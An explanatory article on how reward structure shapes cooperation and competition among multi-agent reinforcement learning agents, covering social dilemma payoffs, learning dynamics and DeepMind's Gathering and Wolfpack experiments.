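# How reward structure leads learning agents to cooperate or compete

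## Agents, rewards and social dilemmas

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how several agents (programs or machines that choose their own actions) learn by trial and error in a shared environment. For example, two delivery robots in a warehouse might share one charging point. Each robot can take a short charge and clear the bay, or stay plugged in until its battery is full while the other waits. Suppose each robot delivers 3 parcels an hour when both take short charges. If only one stays plugged in, it delivers 4 and the other, left with a flat battery, delivers none. If both stay plugged in, they lose most of the hour to queueing and deliver 1 parcel each.

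What the robots learn depends on how their owner scores them. If the owner scores each robot on its own deliveries, a robot that stays plugged in scores 4 instead of 3 when its partner keeps its charges short, and 1 instead of 0 when its partner does not. Both robots therefore tend to learn by trial and error to hog the charger, and the warehouse gets 2 parcels an hour instead of the 6 it would get if both kept their charges short. If the owner scores each robot on the total, staying plugged in lowers its score from 6 to 4 when its partner keeps its charges short, and from 4 to 2 when its partner does not. The owner has changed only the reward structure, the rule that sets how much reward each agent receives for each joint outcome.

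### How an agent learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Nobody tells it which action was right, so it has to try actions to find out which ones bring the most reward, including reward that arrives much later. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Training makes rewarding actions more likely and unrewarding ones less likely, so the policy gradually shifts towards whatever the reward reinforces, whether or not the designer intended that behaviour.

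Because an action can pay off long after the agent takes it, learning methods judge a policy by a discounted sum of rewards:

$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r_i(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ is the list of all the agents' actions at that step, and $r_i$ is the reward that agent $i$ receives for them. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance events. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it counts for almost nothing, so a benefit that distant will hardly affect what the agent learns. The reward $r_i$ goes only to agent $i$ but depends on every agent's actions.

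The model behind this formula is the Markov game, in which several agents act in a changing environment and each receives its own reward at every step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function for each agent. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions. Michael Littman brought the model into reinforcement learning in 1994, according to *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Usually an agent observes only part of the state. For instance, the simulated warehouse robots in *Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observe a five-by-five patch of floor around themselves.

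The simplest way to train agents in such a game is to make each one an independent learner, which learns from its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. The appeal is largely practical. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that an algorithm that tries to learn about every combination of actions soon becomes unworkable as the number of agents grows. If each agent has 8 possible actions, two agents have 64 joint actions, and ten agents have more than a billion.

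The drawback of independent learning is that each agent treats the others as part of a fixed environment. According to Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, this is exactly right as long as the other agents' policies stay fixed, but it fails when they are also learning, because the environment then changes whenever any of them improves. This is a nuisance for an engineer, but not for Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017). In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, they wanted to describe what happens when self-interested learners meet, and a world full of other learners really does change in this way.

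### Four reward structures

Suppose robot A delivers 4 parcels in an hour and robot B delivers none. The robots would learn something different from this under each of four scoring rules.

| Reward structure | What each robot's reward counts | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Its own deliveries | 4 | 0 |
| Shared | The total of both | 4 | 4 |
| Opposed | Its own deliveries minus the other's | 4 | −4 |
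| Mixed | Three quarters its own, one quarter the other's | 3 | 1 |

Under the individual reward, A has no reason to change its behavior. Under the shared reward it does, because the pair delivered 4 parcels in the hour and could have delivered 6. Researchers often call an agent "selfish" when it trains on an individual reward, without implying anything about its motives.

Agents can have similar rewards without sharing one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two agents that both want a prize that only one can win. They are rivals, even though their goals have the same form. Two teammates who win the prize together or not at all do share a reward.

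In chess and two-player poker, one side gains what the other loses, so the agents have no reason to cooperate. Such games are rare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses a catalogue of the 144 distinct games that two players with two actions each can face, where games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the four outcomes. The overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure opposition is rarer still with three players, since two of them can usually gain by combining against the third. Machine learning nevertheless gave purely opposed games a lot of attention. In the paper's citation count, 10–15% of the multi-agent work cited by machine-learning papers dealt with pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers.

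A mixed reward combines an agent's own outcome with someone else's, in any proportion the designer chooses. It is different from a "mixed-motive" game, the literature's term for a situation where the agents' interests partly agree and partly clash. Individual rewards alone can produce such a game, as in the charging robots example.

### Two sources of the structure

Part of the reward structure comes from the environment. If the warehouse gets a second charger, each robot can deliver 4 parcels an hour whatever the other does. The individual reward then no longer does any damage, although the owner has not changed the scoring rule. The conflict arose because chargers were scarce and one robot could strand the other. Leibo and colleagues saw the same thing in a simulated apple-gathering game that always paid one point per apple. The agents learned aggressive policies when apples were scarce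 and when a hit kept a rival out of play for a long time.

The rest comes from the designer, who decides what to count and whom to credit. In the warehouse simulation with the five-by-five view, a robot receives +1 when it brings a requested shelf to the delivery zone and 0 otherwise, so it is rewarded only for its own deliveries. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026) describes a system that instead gives the whole team one reward, based on progress towards goals, finished tasks, efficiency and collision avoidance.

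In both of those systems, a single designer can set every robot's reward. Hammond and colleagues expect shared objectives to arise mostly when one owner deploys several agents on one job. If the two robots belonged to rival courier firms, neither firm could change the reward of the other's robot, so a remedy that depends on changing every robot's reward would be of little use.

### Greed, fear and three small games

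In a social dilemma, mutual cooperation leaves every agent better off than mutual defection, yet each agent has a reason to defect. Four payoffs describe a dilemma between two agents with two choices each. R is the reward each receives when both cooperate, and P is the punishment each receives when both defect. When one defects and the other cooperates, the defector receives T, the temptation, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. The charging robots have R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1.

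Leibo and colleagues, following the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache, require four conditions:

1. R > P. Both agents do better by cooperating than by defecting together.
2. R > S. An agent prefers mutual cooperation to being the only one who cooperates.
3. 2R > T + S. Cooperating together beats taking turns at exploiting each other. Without this condition, mutual cooperation would not be the best the pair could do.
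4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

The fourth condition gives agents a reason to defect and has two parts, greed and fear. Greed (T > R) means that an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator. Fear (P > S) means that an agent that expects its partner to defect does better by defecting too. Both terms refer only to differences between payoffs, as *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* makes explicit, so they apply even to agents with no inner life.

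Greed and fear can occur together or singly, which gives three classic games. In each table the row agent's reward comes first.

Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1), with both greed and fear:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Stag Hunt (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1), with fear only:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
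|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Chicken (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 0), with greed only:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure as the charging problem. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives the usual stories behind the other two games, the Stag Hunt and Chicken. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, which is the best outcome for both, or either can settle for a hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag without help gets nothing. Neither gains by deserting a partner who is sure to turn up, but it is hard to be sure. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can either slow down and steer around the other or drive straight on. Driving on benefits a driver if the other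 gives way, but if neither does, both get the worst possible outcome.

The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) notes that a game keeps its strategic character as long as the inequalities hold, so the robots would still face a Prisoner's Dilemma if T were 5. Using the same R, S, T and P for both agents assumes that they are interchangeable. If one robot were faster or had a bigger battery, each would need its own four values, and *Fairness over Equality* (2026) therefore states the conditions for each agent separately.

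All three tables also reduce cooperation to a single choice, whereas real robots cooperate, or fail to, through thousands of small movements. Leibo and colleagues coined the term "sequential social dilemma" for games where cooperating and defecting are whole policies that the agents have to learn.

"Cooperation" in these games means cooperation within the group of agents, and the four letters represent only those agents' payoffs. Two sellers who both keep their prices high are cooperating in the sense of the first table. Each earns more than it would in a price war, while their customers pay more. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers do it without any agreement. Dafoe and colleagues give the further examples of bidders who rig an auction and students who share answers in an exam. They hypothesize that widespread gains in the ability to cooperate would still do more good than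 harm, but leave open when this holds.

### Where learning could come to rest

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. A game can have several equilibria, and an equilibrium can be bad for every agent.

We can find the equilibria of a small game with a few comparisons, by fixing what the partner does and checking which of the agent's two rewards is larger. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns more against both a cooperator (4 against 3) and a defector (1 against 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It gives each agent 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3. In the Stag Hunt, the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate (4 against 3), and the best reply to a defector is to defect (1 against 0). The game therefore has one equilibrium in which both hunt the stag and another in which both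 hunt hares. In a third, each hunter chooses at random, with even odds for these rewards. In Chicken, the best reply is always the opposite of what the partner does, so in each of the two equilibria without random choice, one driver gives way and the other goes straight.

Garrido-Merchán suggests freezing one player's action, which leaves the other with an ordinary single-agent problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply is the same whichever action is frozen, so an independent learner can find it while ignoring its partner's choice. In the Stag Hunt, the best reply depends on what the partner does, and during training the partner's policy keeps changing because it is learning too.

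Theory offers limited help once the game has many states. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) describes the link between independent learning and equilibrium in Markov games as much less understood than in simpler settings. When the agents' rewards are neither identical nor opposed, the existing positive results typically rely on some coordination between the learners or on processing their policies after training, and independent learners have neither. An equilibrium is a point where learning could stop, but whether two hunters who start by choosing at random end up hunting the stag or the hares depends on how their choices change as they learn.

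## How rewards turn into strategies during learning

Two hunters who begin by choosing at random can reach an equilibrium only through the rule each uses to change its own behaviour after each reward. Policy-gradient methods, a large family of such rules, adjust a policy in the direction that raises its average reward. For an agent with two actions and no memory of earlier rounds, the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

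### From one reward to a changed habit

An agent stores a preference $\theta$, which can be any real number, and cooperates with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Its partner cooperates with probability $q$. At $\theta = 0$ the agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and it cooperates more often as $\theta$ rises.

REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, changes the preference $\theta$ in proportion to the reward $r$ the agent just received. After cooperating, the agent raises $\theta$ by $\alpha r(1-p)$, where the learning rate $\alpha$ is a small number that sets the step size. After defecting, it lowers $\theta$ by $\alpha r p$. Any positive reward therefore makes the agent more likely to repeat the action it just took, and a larger reward increases that likelihood more.

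Suppose the two charging robots start at even odds with $\alpha = 0.1$. Their first round can go four ways:

| Agent | Partner | Reward | Change in $\theta$ | New $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | +0.15 | 0.537 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 4 | −0.20 | 0.450 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | −0.05 | 0.488 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, so $\theta$ falls by an average of 0.025 per round. But a single round of mutual cooperation raises it by six times that amount, so a robot's $\theta$ can rise or fall by chance over the first dozen rounds, though it tends to fall over hundreds.

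To get the average for any game, we weight each change by how often it happens. Cooperating earns $qR + (1-q)S$ on average, and defecting earns $qT + (1-q)P$. The agent cooperates with probability $p$ and defects with probability $1-p$, so the average change is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, p(1-p)\,\big[\,q(R-T) + (1-q)(S-P)\,\big]$$

The bracket is the gain from cooperating instead of defecting against this partner. Greed makes its first term negative, and fear makes its second negative. The factor $p(1-p)$ is always positive, so it affects only the speed of learning.

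In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both differences are −1, so the bracket is −1 whatever the partner does, and cooperation declines on average from any starting point. In the Stag Hunt, the bracket is $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$, so an agent learns to cooperate if its partner cooperates more than half the time and to defect if its partner cooperates less than that. In Chicken, it is $1 - 2q$, so the agent learns to do the opposite of what its partner mostly does. Two drivers whose habits differ slightly at first therefore become more different until one reliably gives way.

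All of these results are derived mathematically, not from experiments. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) derive the same form for the preference. They add that the probability $p$ changes in proportion to $p^2(1-p)^2$, because a change in preference has little effect on an agent that is already nearly certain. They also prove that a whole population of such learners, meeting at random in a Prisoner's Dilemma, ends in defection whatever mix of habits it starts with. The proof covers the average update and leaves out random variation from individual rounds.

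### Basins of attraction

The Stag Hunt is harder to predict because both hunters are learning, so $q$ changes too. Suppose hunter A starts with a 0.7 probability of hunting stag and hunter B with 0.4. A's bracket is −0.2 and B's is +0.4. With the factor $p(1-p)$ included, A's preference falls by $0.042\alpha$ while B's rises by $0.096\alpha$. B moves towards the stag faster than A moves away from it, so both soon cooperate more than half the time. From then on, each one's cooperation strengthens the other's. If B had started at 0.2, A's preference would have fallen by $0.126\alpha$ and B's would have risen by only $0.064\alpha$, and both would have ended up hunting hares.

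A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning ends in the same final behaviour. With these payoffs and equal learning rates, the boundary between the two basins is the line $p + q = 1$. Pairs that start above it learn to hunt stag, and pairs that start below it learn to hunt hares. The equilibrium in which both hunters choose each option with probability 1/2 lies on the boundary, and almost any disturbance moves the pair away from it.

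The boundary moves with the payoffs. An agent learns to hunt the stag when its partner does so with a probability above

$$q^* = \frac{P-S}{(R-T)+(P-S)}$$

Hunting stag earns a hunter more on average only if the partner hunts stag with a probability above 1/2. If a lone stag hunter lost 9 points instead of getting nothing, this threshold would rise to 10/11, and only pairs that already cooperated a great deal would keep doing so. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) proves that in some Stag Hunts, policy gradient has a low probability of reaching the stag outcome, even though that outcome gives both players their highest reward. Mixing part of the partner's reward into the agent's own also changes these payoffs and moves the threshold.

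In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026), Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues measured a basin by running the learning process from each point of a 21-by-21 grid of starting policies. Ordinary policy gradient reached cooperation in their Stag Hunt from 119 of the 441 starting points (27.0%). They point out that the standard convergence theorems guarantee that a pair starting close enough to a stable equilibrium will reach it, but don't predict where a pair starting elsewhere will end up.

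### Why the first rounds count

An untrained policy acts roughly at random, so $q$ starts close to one half. This makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can determine the outcome of the Stag Hunt. If a lone stag hunter loses 1 point, the bracket at $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-2) = -0.5$, and both agents start to shift towards hunting hares. This is a sensible reply to a partner that acts at random, but by the time the partner stops doing so, it has learned to hunt hares too.

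In games with more than two strategies, the reward for random behaviour can affect what agents learn as much as the equilibrium payoffs do. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) gives the example of a harvesting game with young and old corn. Changing how long the corn stays young doesn't alter the payoff of either equilibrium, but it does alter the reward an agent gets by wandering about and picking whatever it finds. Untrained agents behave this way, so the change shifts the basins of attraction.

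An agent's early choices also affect which data it collects later. When its probability of cooperating, $p$, is 0.5, it cooperates every other round on average. At $p = 0.01$, it cooperates once in a hundred rounds. Its probability of cooperating also changes more than 600 times more slowly than at $p = 0.5$ if the bracketed term is the same, because the rate of change is proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$. If its partner has become cooperative, the agent will take a long time to find out. An action that did badly against a random partner may therefore never be tried often enough against a trained partner to judge it.

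The slowdown follows from the formula, but whether it determines outcomes in a richer game has to be measured. Leibo and colleagues measured how early training runs diverge in their apple-gathering game.

### Q-learning and the role of exploration

Q-learning works differently. The agent keeps an estimate of each action's long-run value, here $Q(C)$ for cooperating and $Q(D)$ for defecting, and mostly takes the action with the higher estimate. After taking action $a$ and receiving reward $r$, it moves that action's estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a new target:

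$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(a') - Q(a)\,\big]$$

After each action, the agent moves its estimate of that action's value toward the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. It doesn't update its estimate for the other action, even if that estimate is out of date.

The agent therefore needs to sometimes try the action that looks worse. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, it picks at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the higher estimate. Under the Boltzmann rule, it takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ sets how much it explores. The larger the gap between the estimates, the less often a Boltzmann agent tries the worse-looking action.

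Exploration has a simple effect on a preference like $\theta$. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, analyse agents that learn values and a policy side by side and receive a bonus for keeping their choices varied. The average change in preference then has two parts:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \big[Q(C) - Q(D)\big] - \eta\,\theta$$

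The first part pushes the agent towards the better action. The second, whose strength $\eta$ measures exploration, pulls the preference back towards indifference, so old experience loses influence. For the charging robots the first part is always −1, and $\theta$ settles at $-1/\eta$. With $\eta = 1$ the robots still cooperate 27% of the time, and with $\eta = 0.25$ less than 2%. Exploration alone keeps some cooperation going in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it does not make cooperating more rewarding than defecting.

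Too little exploration can produce more cooperation than this, by a kind of mistake. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) two epsilon-greedy learners play a donation game, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent can pay a cost $c$ to give its partner a benefit $b$. Mutual defection is the only true equilibrium. The analysis nevertheless finds a second resting state whenever

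$$\varepsilon < 1 - \sqrt{c/b}$$

For $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, the limit is about 0.29. Learners whose starting estimates are identical and sufficiently optimistic end up in this state, and with $\varepsilon$ close to zero they cooperate nearly all the time. While both cooperate, each keeps updating $Q(C)$, which falls from its optimistic starting value until it reaches $Q(D)$. Both then switch to defecting. Mutual defection gives a low reward, so $Q(D)$ falls faster than $Q(C)$ did, and both switch back to cooperating. A learner that explored more would learn that defecting against a cooperator gives the highest reward, and above the limit the state disappears.

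*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) simulated epsilon-greedy learners without memory in a range of Prisoner's Dilemmas. The learners settled on mutual defection in only some of the games. In the rest, they cooperated in recurring but unpredictable cycles, defecting whenever their estimate of the value of cooperating fell below their estimate for defecting. Retaliation can't explain these cycles, because the agents don't remember what their partner did. The same learning process can also keep agents stuck in defection. *Learned Collusion* (2023) points out that when a learner's partner mostly defects, the learner's occasional experiments show that defecting is better.

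Noisy updates can move learners from one basin to the other. In the same 2026 work on changing environments, Geng and colleagues started Q-learners at mutual defection in a Stag Hunt with $R = 4$, $S = 0$, $T = 2$ and $P = 1$. The agents gathered a batch of rounds before each update. Small batches made the updates noisy, and the pair soon jumped to mutual cooperation, whereas large batches kept it in defection. Geng and colleagues derived jump rates that fall exponentially with batch size. When exploration is rare, jumps towards cooperation are more frequent than jumps towards defection if $R + S > T + P$, which is equivalent to $q^* < 1/2$. The starting basin therefore reliably predicts where a pair ends up only if the updates have little noise or training is short.

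### Cooperation that ends after two million steps

*Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) finds that Boltzmann Q-learning with little exploration has three resting points in the Stag Hunt. Two are stable, and the starting point determines which of them the agents reach. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, learning without exploration always leads to defection. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, object that models of this type tacitly assume that agents update their estimates for both actions at every step, whereas ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action just taken.

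Their own model multiplies each estimate's update by the probability of taking that action. They compared it with actual runs of two Q-learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma with $R = 3$, $S = 0$, $T = 5$ and $P = 1$, at temperature 1, learning rate 0.01 and discount factor 0.8. Under the older models, the pair should settle within a few hundred steps at a cooperation probability of about 0.23 each, but the runs did not. In one, the agents started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, soon seemed to have learned to cooperate, and continued for about two million steps. Cooperation then collapsed into a long lopsided phase in which one agent hardly ever cooperated, and after that the pair oscillated without end. A run that began with cooperation probabilities near 0.5 went straight into the lopsided phase and started oscillating after about 70,000 steps.

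Cooperation lasts so long because the agents almost never try defecting. Against a steady cooperator, $Q(C)$ approaches $3/(1-0.8) = 15$, while the correct value of $Q(D)$ is $5 + 0.8 \times 15 = 17$. If the agent's estimate of $Q(D)$ is still 5, the gap of 10 at temperature 1 means that it defects about once in 22,000 steps, and each defection moves the estimate only 1% of the way to the correct value.

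Goll and colleagues attribute the oscillations to the same lag. When the agent that mostly defects finally raises its estimate of the value of cooperating, it starts to cooperate, which makes defecting more profitable for its partner. The partner then almost stops cooperating, and the two swap roles. In the model, this happens at temperature 1 when the discount factor exceeds about 0.75. Below that value, every pair eventually settles at 0.23.

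Starting estimates also matter. Both runs began with estimates near zero, the lowest possible value in this game. When Goll and colleagues started them around 25, the highest possible value, the long intermediate phases did not occur. This makes sense because an agent favors an action with an inflated estimate until it has tried that action often enough to correct the estimate.

The selfish Q-learners in the first run cooperated only temporarily in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but anyone who had stopped the run after 100,000 steps, or even a million, would have reported that they had learned to cooperate. Goll and colleagues advise looking at all the value estimates as well as the behaviour, since a slow drift in the estimate for the neglected action may be the only sign that the run has not finished. For some real systems, the temporary phase is the only one anybody will ever see, since a controller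 that learned once an hour would need 228 years for two million steps. Even then, the cooperation is unreliable, because a partner that started defecting could exploit an agent that had never properly tested its alternative.

### Large populations and changing environments

So far the payoffs have stayed fixed, but they often change. If too many agents overfish a lake, everyone's next catch is smaller. In *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*, Geng, Barfuss and Chen studied 100 Q-learners on a grid, each playing with its neighbours in one of two states. Cooperating always lowered an agent's own payoff by 0.5 and gave the neighbour 5 in the good state and 1.2 in the poor one. Mutual cooperation led to the good state with probability 0.8, and any defection reduced this to 0.3. Both states were Prisoner's Dilemmas, yet at a discount factor of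 0.8 the agents learned to cooperate fully in both. When the benefit was 1.2 in both states, they did not.

A simpler version, from *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, makes the reason plain. There mutual cooperation always leads to the good state, and any defection leads to the poor one. An agent that defects once saves the cost $c$ now. In the next round it finds itself in the poor state, where its partner's cooperation brings $b_B$ instead of $b_A$. Cooperating is therefore the better choice if

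$$\gamma\,(b_A - b_B) > c$$

With benefits of 5 and 2 and a cost of 1, defection still gives a higher payoff in a single round, but the environment adds a delayed penalty that outweighs this gain for any discount factor above one third. The penalty weakens in larger groups if each defector adds only its own share to the risk of decline. In simulations with 105 agents, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became rarer as the groups grew.

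Unlike these agents, those in *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (Wang, Hua and Liu, 2026) cannot see which state they are in. They keep one estimate per action while a shared resource rises and falls with the general level of cooperation. In one version, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when the resource is exhausted and favours cooperation when it is plentiful, switching at half capacity. The outcome depends on both the population's initial habits and the initial level of the resource. A population that starts with little cooperation and a low resource ends up depleting it, but starting with enough of either can lead to a plentiful resource and high cooperation.

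When each cooperator restored more of the resource, a wider range of starting points led to the favourable outcome. The worst starting point still led to depletion, even when the resource could grow with only a third of the population cooperating. These results come from equations for the population average. Equations of this kind closely matched simulations of 1,000 agents in a related version of the game. If the resource reacts very fast, it can run out before the agents have learned anything, and in this model an exhausted resource never recovers.

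A population can also change its own payoffs by changing who meets whom. Russell and colleagues let pairs stay together only if both have just cooperated, and give everyone else a new partner at random. Cooperating now then brings a better partner in the next round, if some partners are better than others. For meetings of two rounds, the net advantage of cooperating is $b\,\mathrm{Var} - 2c$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of cooperation probabilities across the population. The advantage is negative when all agents are identical, because the variance is zero. For payoffs like the charging robots' ($b = 3$, $c = 1$), it is negative in any population, because the variance cannot exceed one quarter. Longer meetings make it easier for the advantage to be positive.

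### What two-action models leave out

The agents in the basic derivations have two actions and no memory of what their partner did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation between such agents declines from any starting level. This result doesn't apply to agents that remember their partner's last move, because they can use more policies, including reciprocation. The state of a lake or a pasture also reflects past behaviour, which is partly why cooperation can survive there.

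These models also assume that an agent can cooperate as soon as it chooses to, but in a sequential social dilemma it first has to learn how. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* describes a Stag Hunt played on a map, where the stag runs away. The agents never learned to hunt it, because two agents moving at random hardly ever step on the stag at the same moment, so they almost never receive the reward that would have started them cooperating. When the same game is played as a payoff table, two untrained hunters catch the stag in a quarter of all rounds.

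## The Gathering and Wolfpack experiments

In 2017, Leibo and colleagues at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built two small computer games to study how selfish agents behave when they must learn both how to cooperate or defect and whether doing so benefits them.

They first had to say what cooperation means when it is spread over hundreds of moves. Under their definition, a Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if it has two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting, whose long-run payoffs satisfy the four conditions for a social dilemma from at least some states. Let $\pi^C$ be a cooperative policy and $\pi^D$ a defecting one, and let $V_1(x, y)$ be the first agent's discounted sum of rewards when it follows policy $x$ and its partner follows $y$. The four payoffs are then

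$$R = V_1(\pi^C,\pi^C), \quad S = V_1(\pi^C,\pi^D), \quad T = V_1(\pi^D,\pi^C), \quad P = V_1(\pi^D,\pi^D)$$

Researchers still have to decide which policies belong in each set. Leibo and colleagues suggest choosing a measurable behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and setting two cut-offs. A policy below the lower cut-off counts as cooperative, one above the upper cut-off counts as defecting, and one in between belongs to neither set. The choice of behaviour is a judgement about the game and can be misleading. In a later experiment with a similar game, for example, attacks on rivals kept the food supply from running out.

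### Gathering

In Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back after a fixed time. Either agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. A hit doesn't directly change either agent's reward, but removing the other agent lets the shooter collect apples alone until it returns.

Each agent learned independently with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of every action from the image the agent observes. Simple Q-learning looks these values up in a table instead. The networks were tiny by present standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units. An agent saw 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and had eight actions: stepping in any of four directions, turning left or right, firing the beam and standing still. At first all its actions were random,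 and by the end one in ten was. Training lasted 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each.

Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long an agent stayed out of the game after being hit. They measured how often agents fired relative to the time both were in play. Agents learned to fire often when apples grew back slowly and removals were long, and fired less when apples were plentiful or removals were short. At the highest regrowth rate, apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, so an agent gained nothing by removing the other.

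The differences in beam use between these environments appeared "quite early in training" and mostly persisted. When further training changed an agent's beam use, it almost always increased it. Because the comparison is between environments, it shows that scarcity takes effect early. It does not show that the first episodes commit a pair of agents to peace or conflict, though people sometimes cite it as evidence for that. It would take many runs that differ only in their random starts to test whether chance events at the start can send two runs of the same environment in different directions, as the gradient account of early lock-in predicts for some games.

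### From trained agents to a payoff table

The four payoffs of Gathering can't be read off its rules, because they depend on how well agents carry out each strategy. Leibo and colleagues therefore estimated them by experiment:

1. They took agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals as the cooperators, and agents trained with scarce apples and long removals as the defectors.
2. They drew a cooperator and a defector for each of the two players, matched them in the possible combinations, and let each match run for one episode.
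3. They entered the rewards in the corresponding cells of a two-by-two table, and repeated the draw until the averages settled.

The result is an empirical payoff matrix, computed separately for each combination of apple and removal times. The equivalent for the charging robots would be to train some in a warehouse with spare chargers and others in one with too few, then record how much each kind delivers when they share a floor.

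Some settings of Gathering were not dilemmas. Most of the others had the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. There is greed, in the technical sense, because an agent gains by removing a peaceful rival and taking all the apples. There is also fear, because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one ends up with less than it would by being aggressive too. Two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets.

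One weakness of the method is that the cooperators learned in environments where agents had little reason to shoot. They had little practice at dodging, so their payoff against a defector, $S$, may be lower than it would be for an agent that left its rival alone but had learned to dodge.

### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves that chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, each wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, receives a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. The rule is based on the idea that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers, while two can defend it. Unlike Gathering, Wolfpack therefore gives each agent a larger individual reward for succeeding together.

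The experiment varied the capture radius and the size of the team reward relative to the lone reward. Raising either one increased the average number of wolves present at a capture. Part of the radius effect may be mechanical, since a wider circle will more often contain a second wolf that was chasing the prey independently. But the agents also learned to coordinate in two ways. In some runs the wolves found each other first and then hunted together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited beside it until its partner arrived.

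To build the payoff matrices, the researchers took cooperators from environments with a large bonus and radius, and defectors from environments with a small bonus and radius. Depending on the settings, the matrices were Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts or games of Chicken.

### The harder strategy to learn

Both games can thus reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the payoff table held everything that mattered, a change to the agents should push cooperation in the same direction in both. Leibo and colleagues tried three such changes, and one of them did not:

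| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| They discount the future less | More defection | More defection |
| They learn from a larger store of past experience | Less defection | Less defection |
| They have larger neural networks | More defection | Less defection |

They attribute the last row to a difference in which strategy is harder to learn. In Gathering, picking apples hardly depends on what the other agent does, but hitting a moving rival with a beam does, so a larger network helps most with defection. In Wolfpack, a lone wolf can ignore its partner, but hunting as a pair requires adjusting to where the partner is, so a larger network helps most with cooperation. Changing $R$, $S$, $T$ and $P$ cannot represent this difference, because the four payoffs give the value of a strategy once an agent can carry it out and don't include how long it takes to learn.

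This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results. It rests on two games and an argument about what each strategy requires, without a separate measurement of how hard each strategy is. The Stag Hunt with a moving stag, where untrained agents almost never made a joint catch, gives it some independent support.

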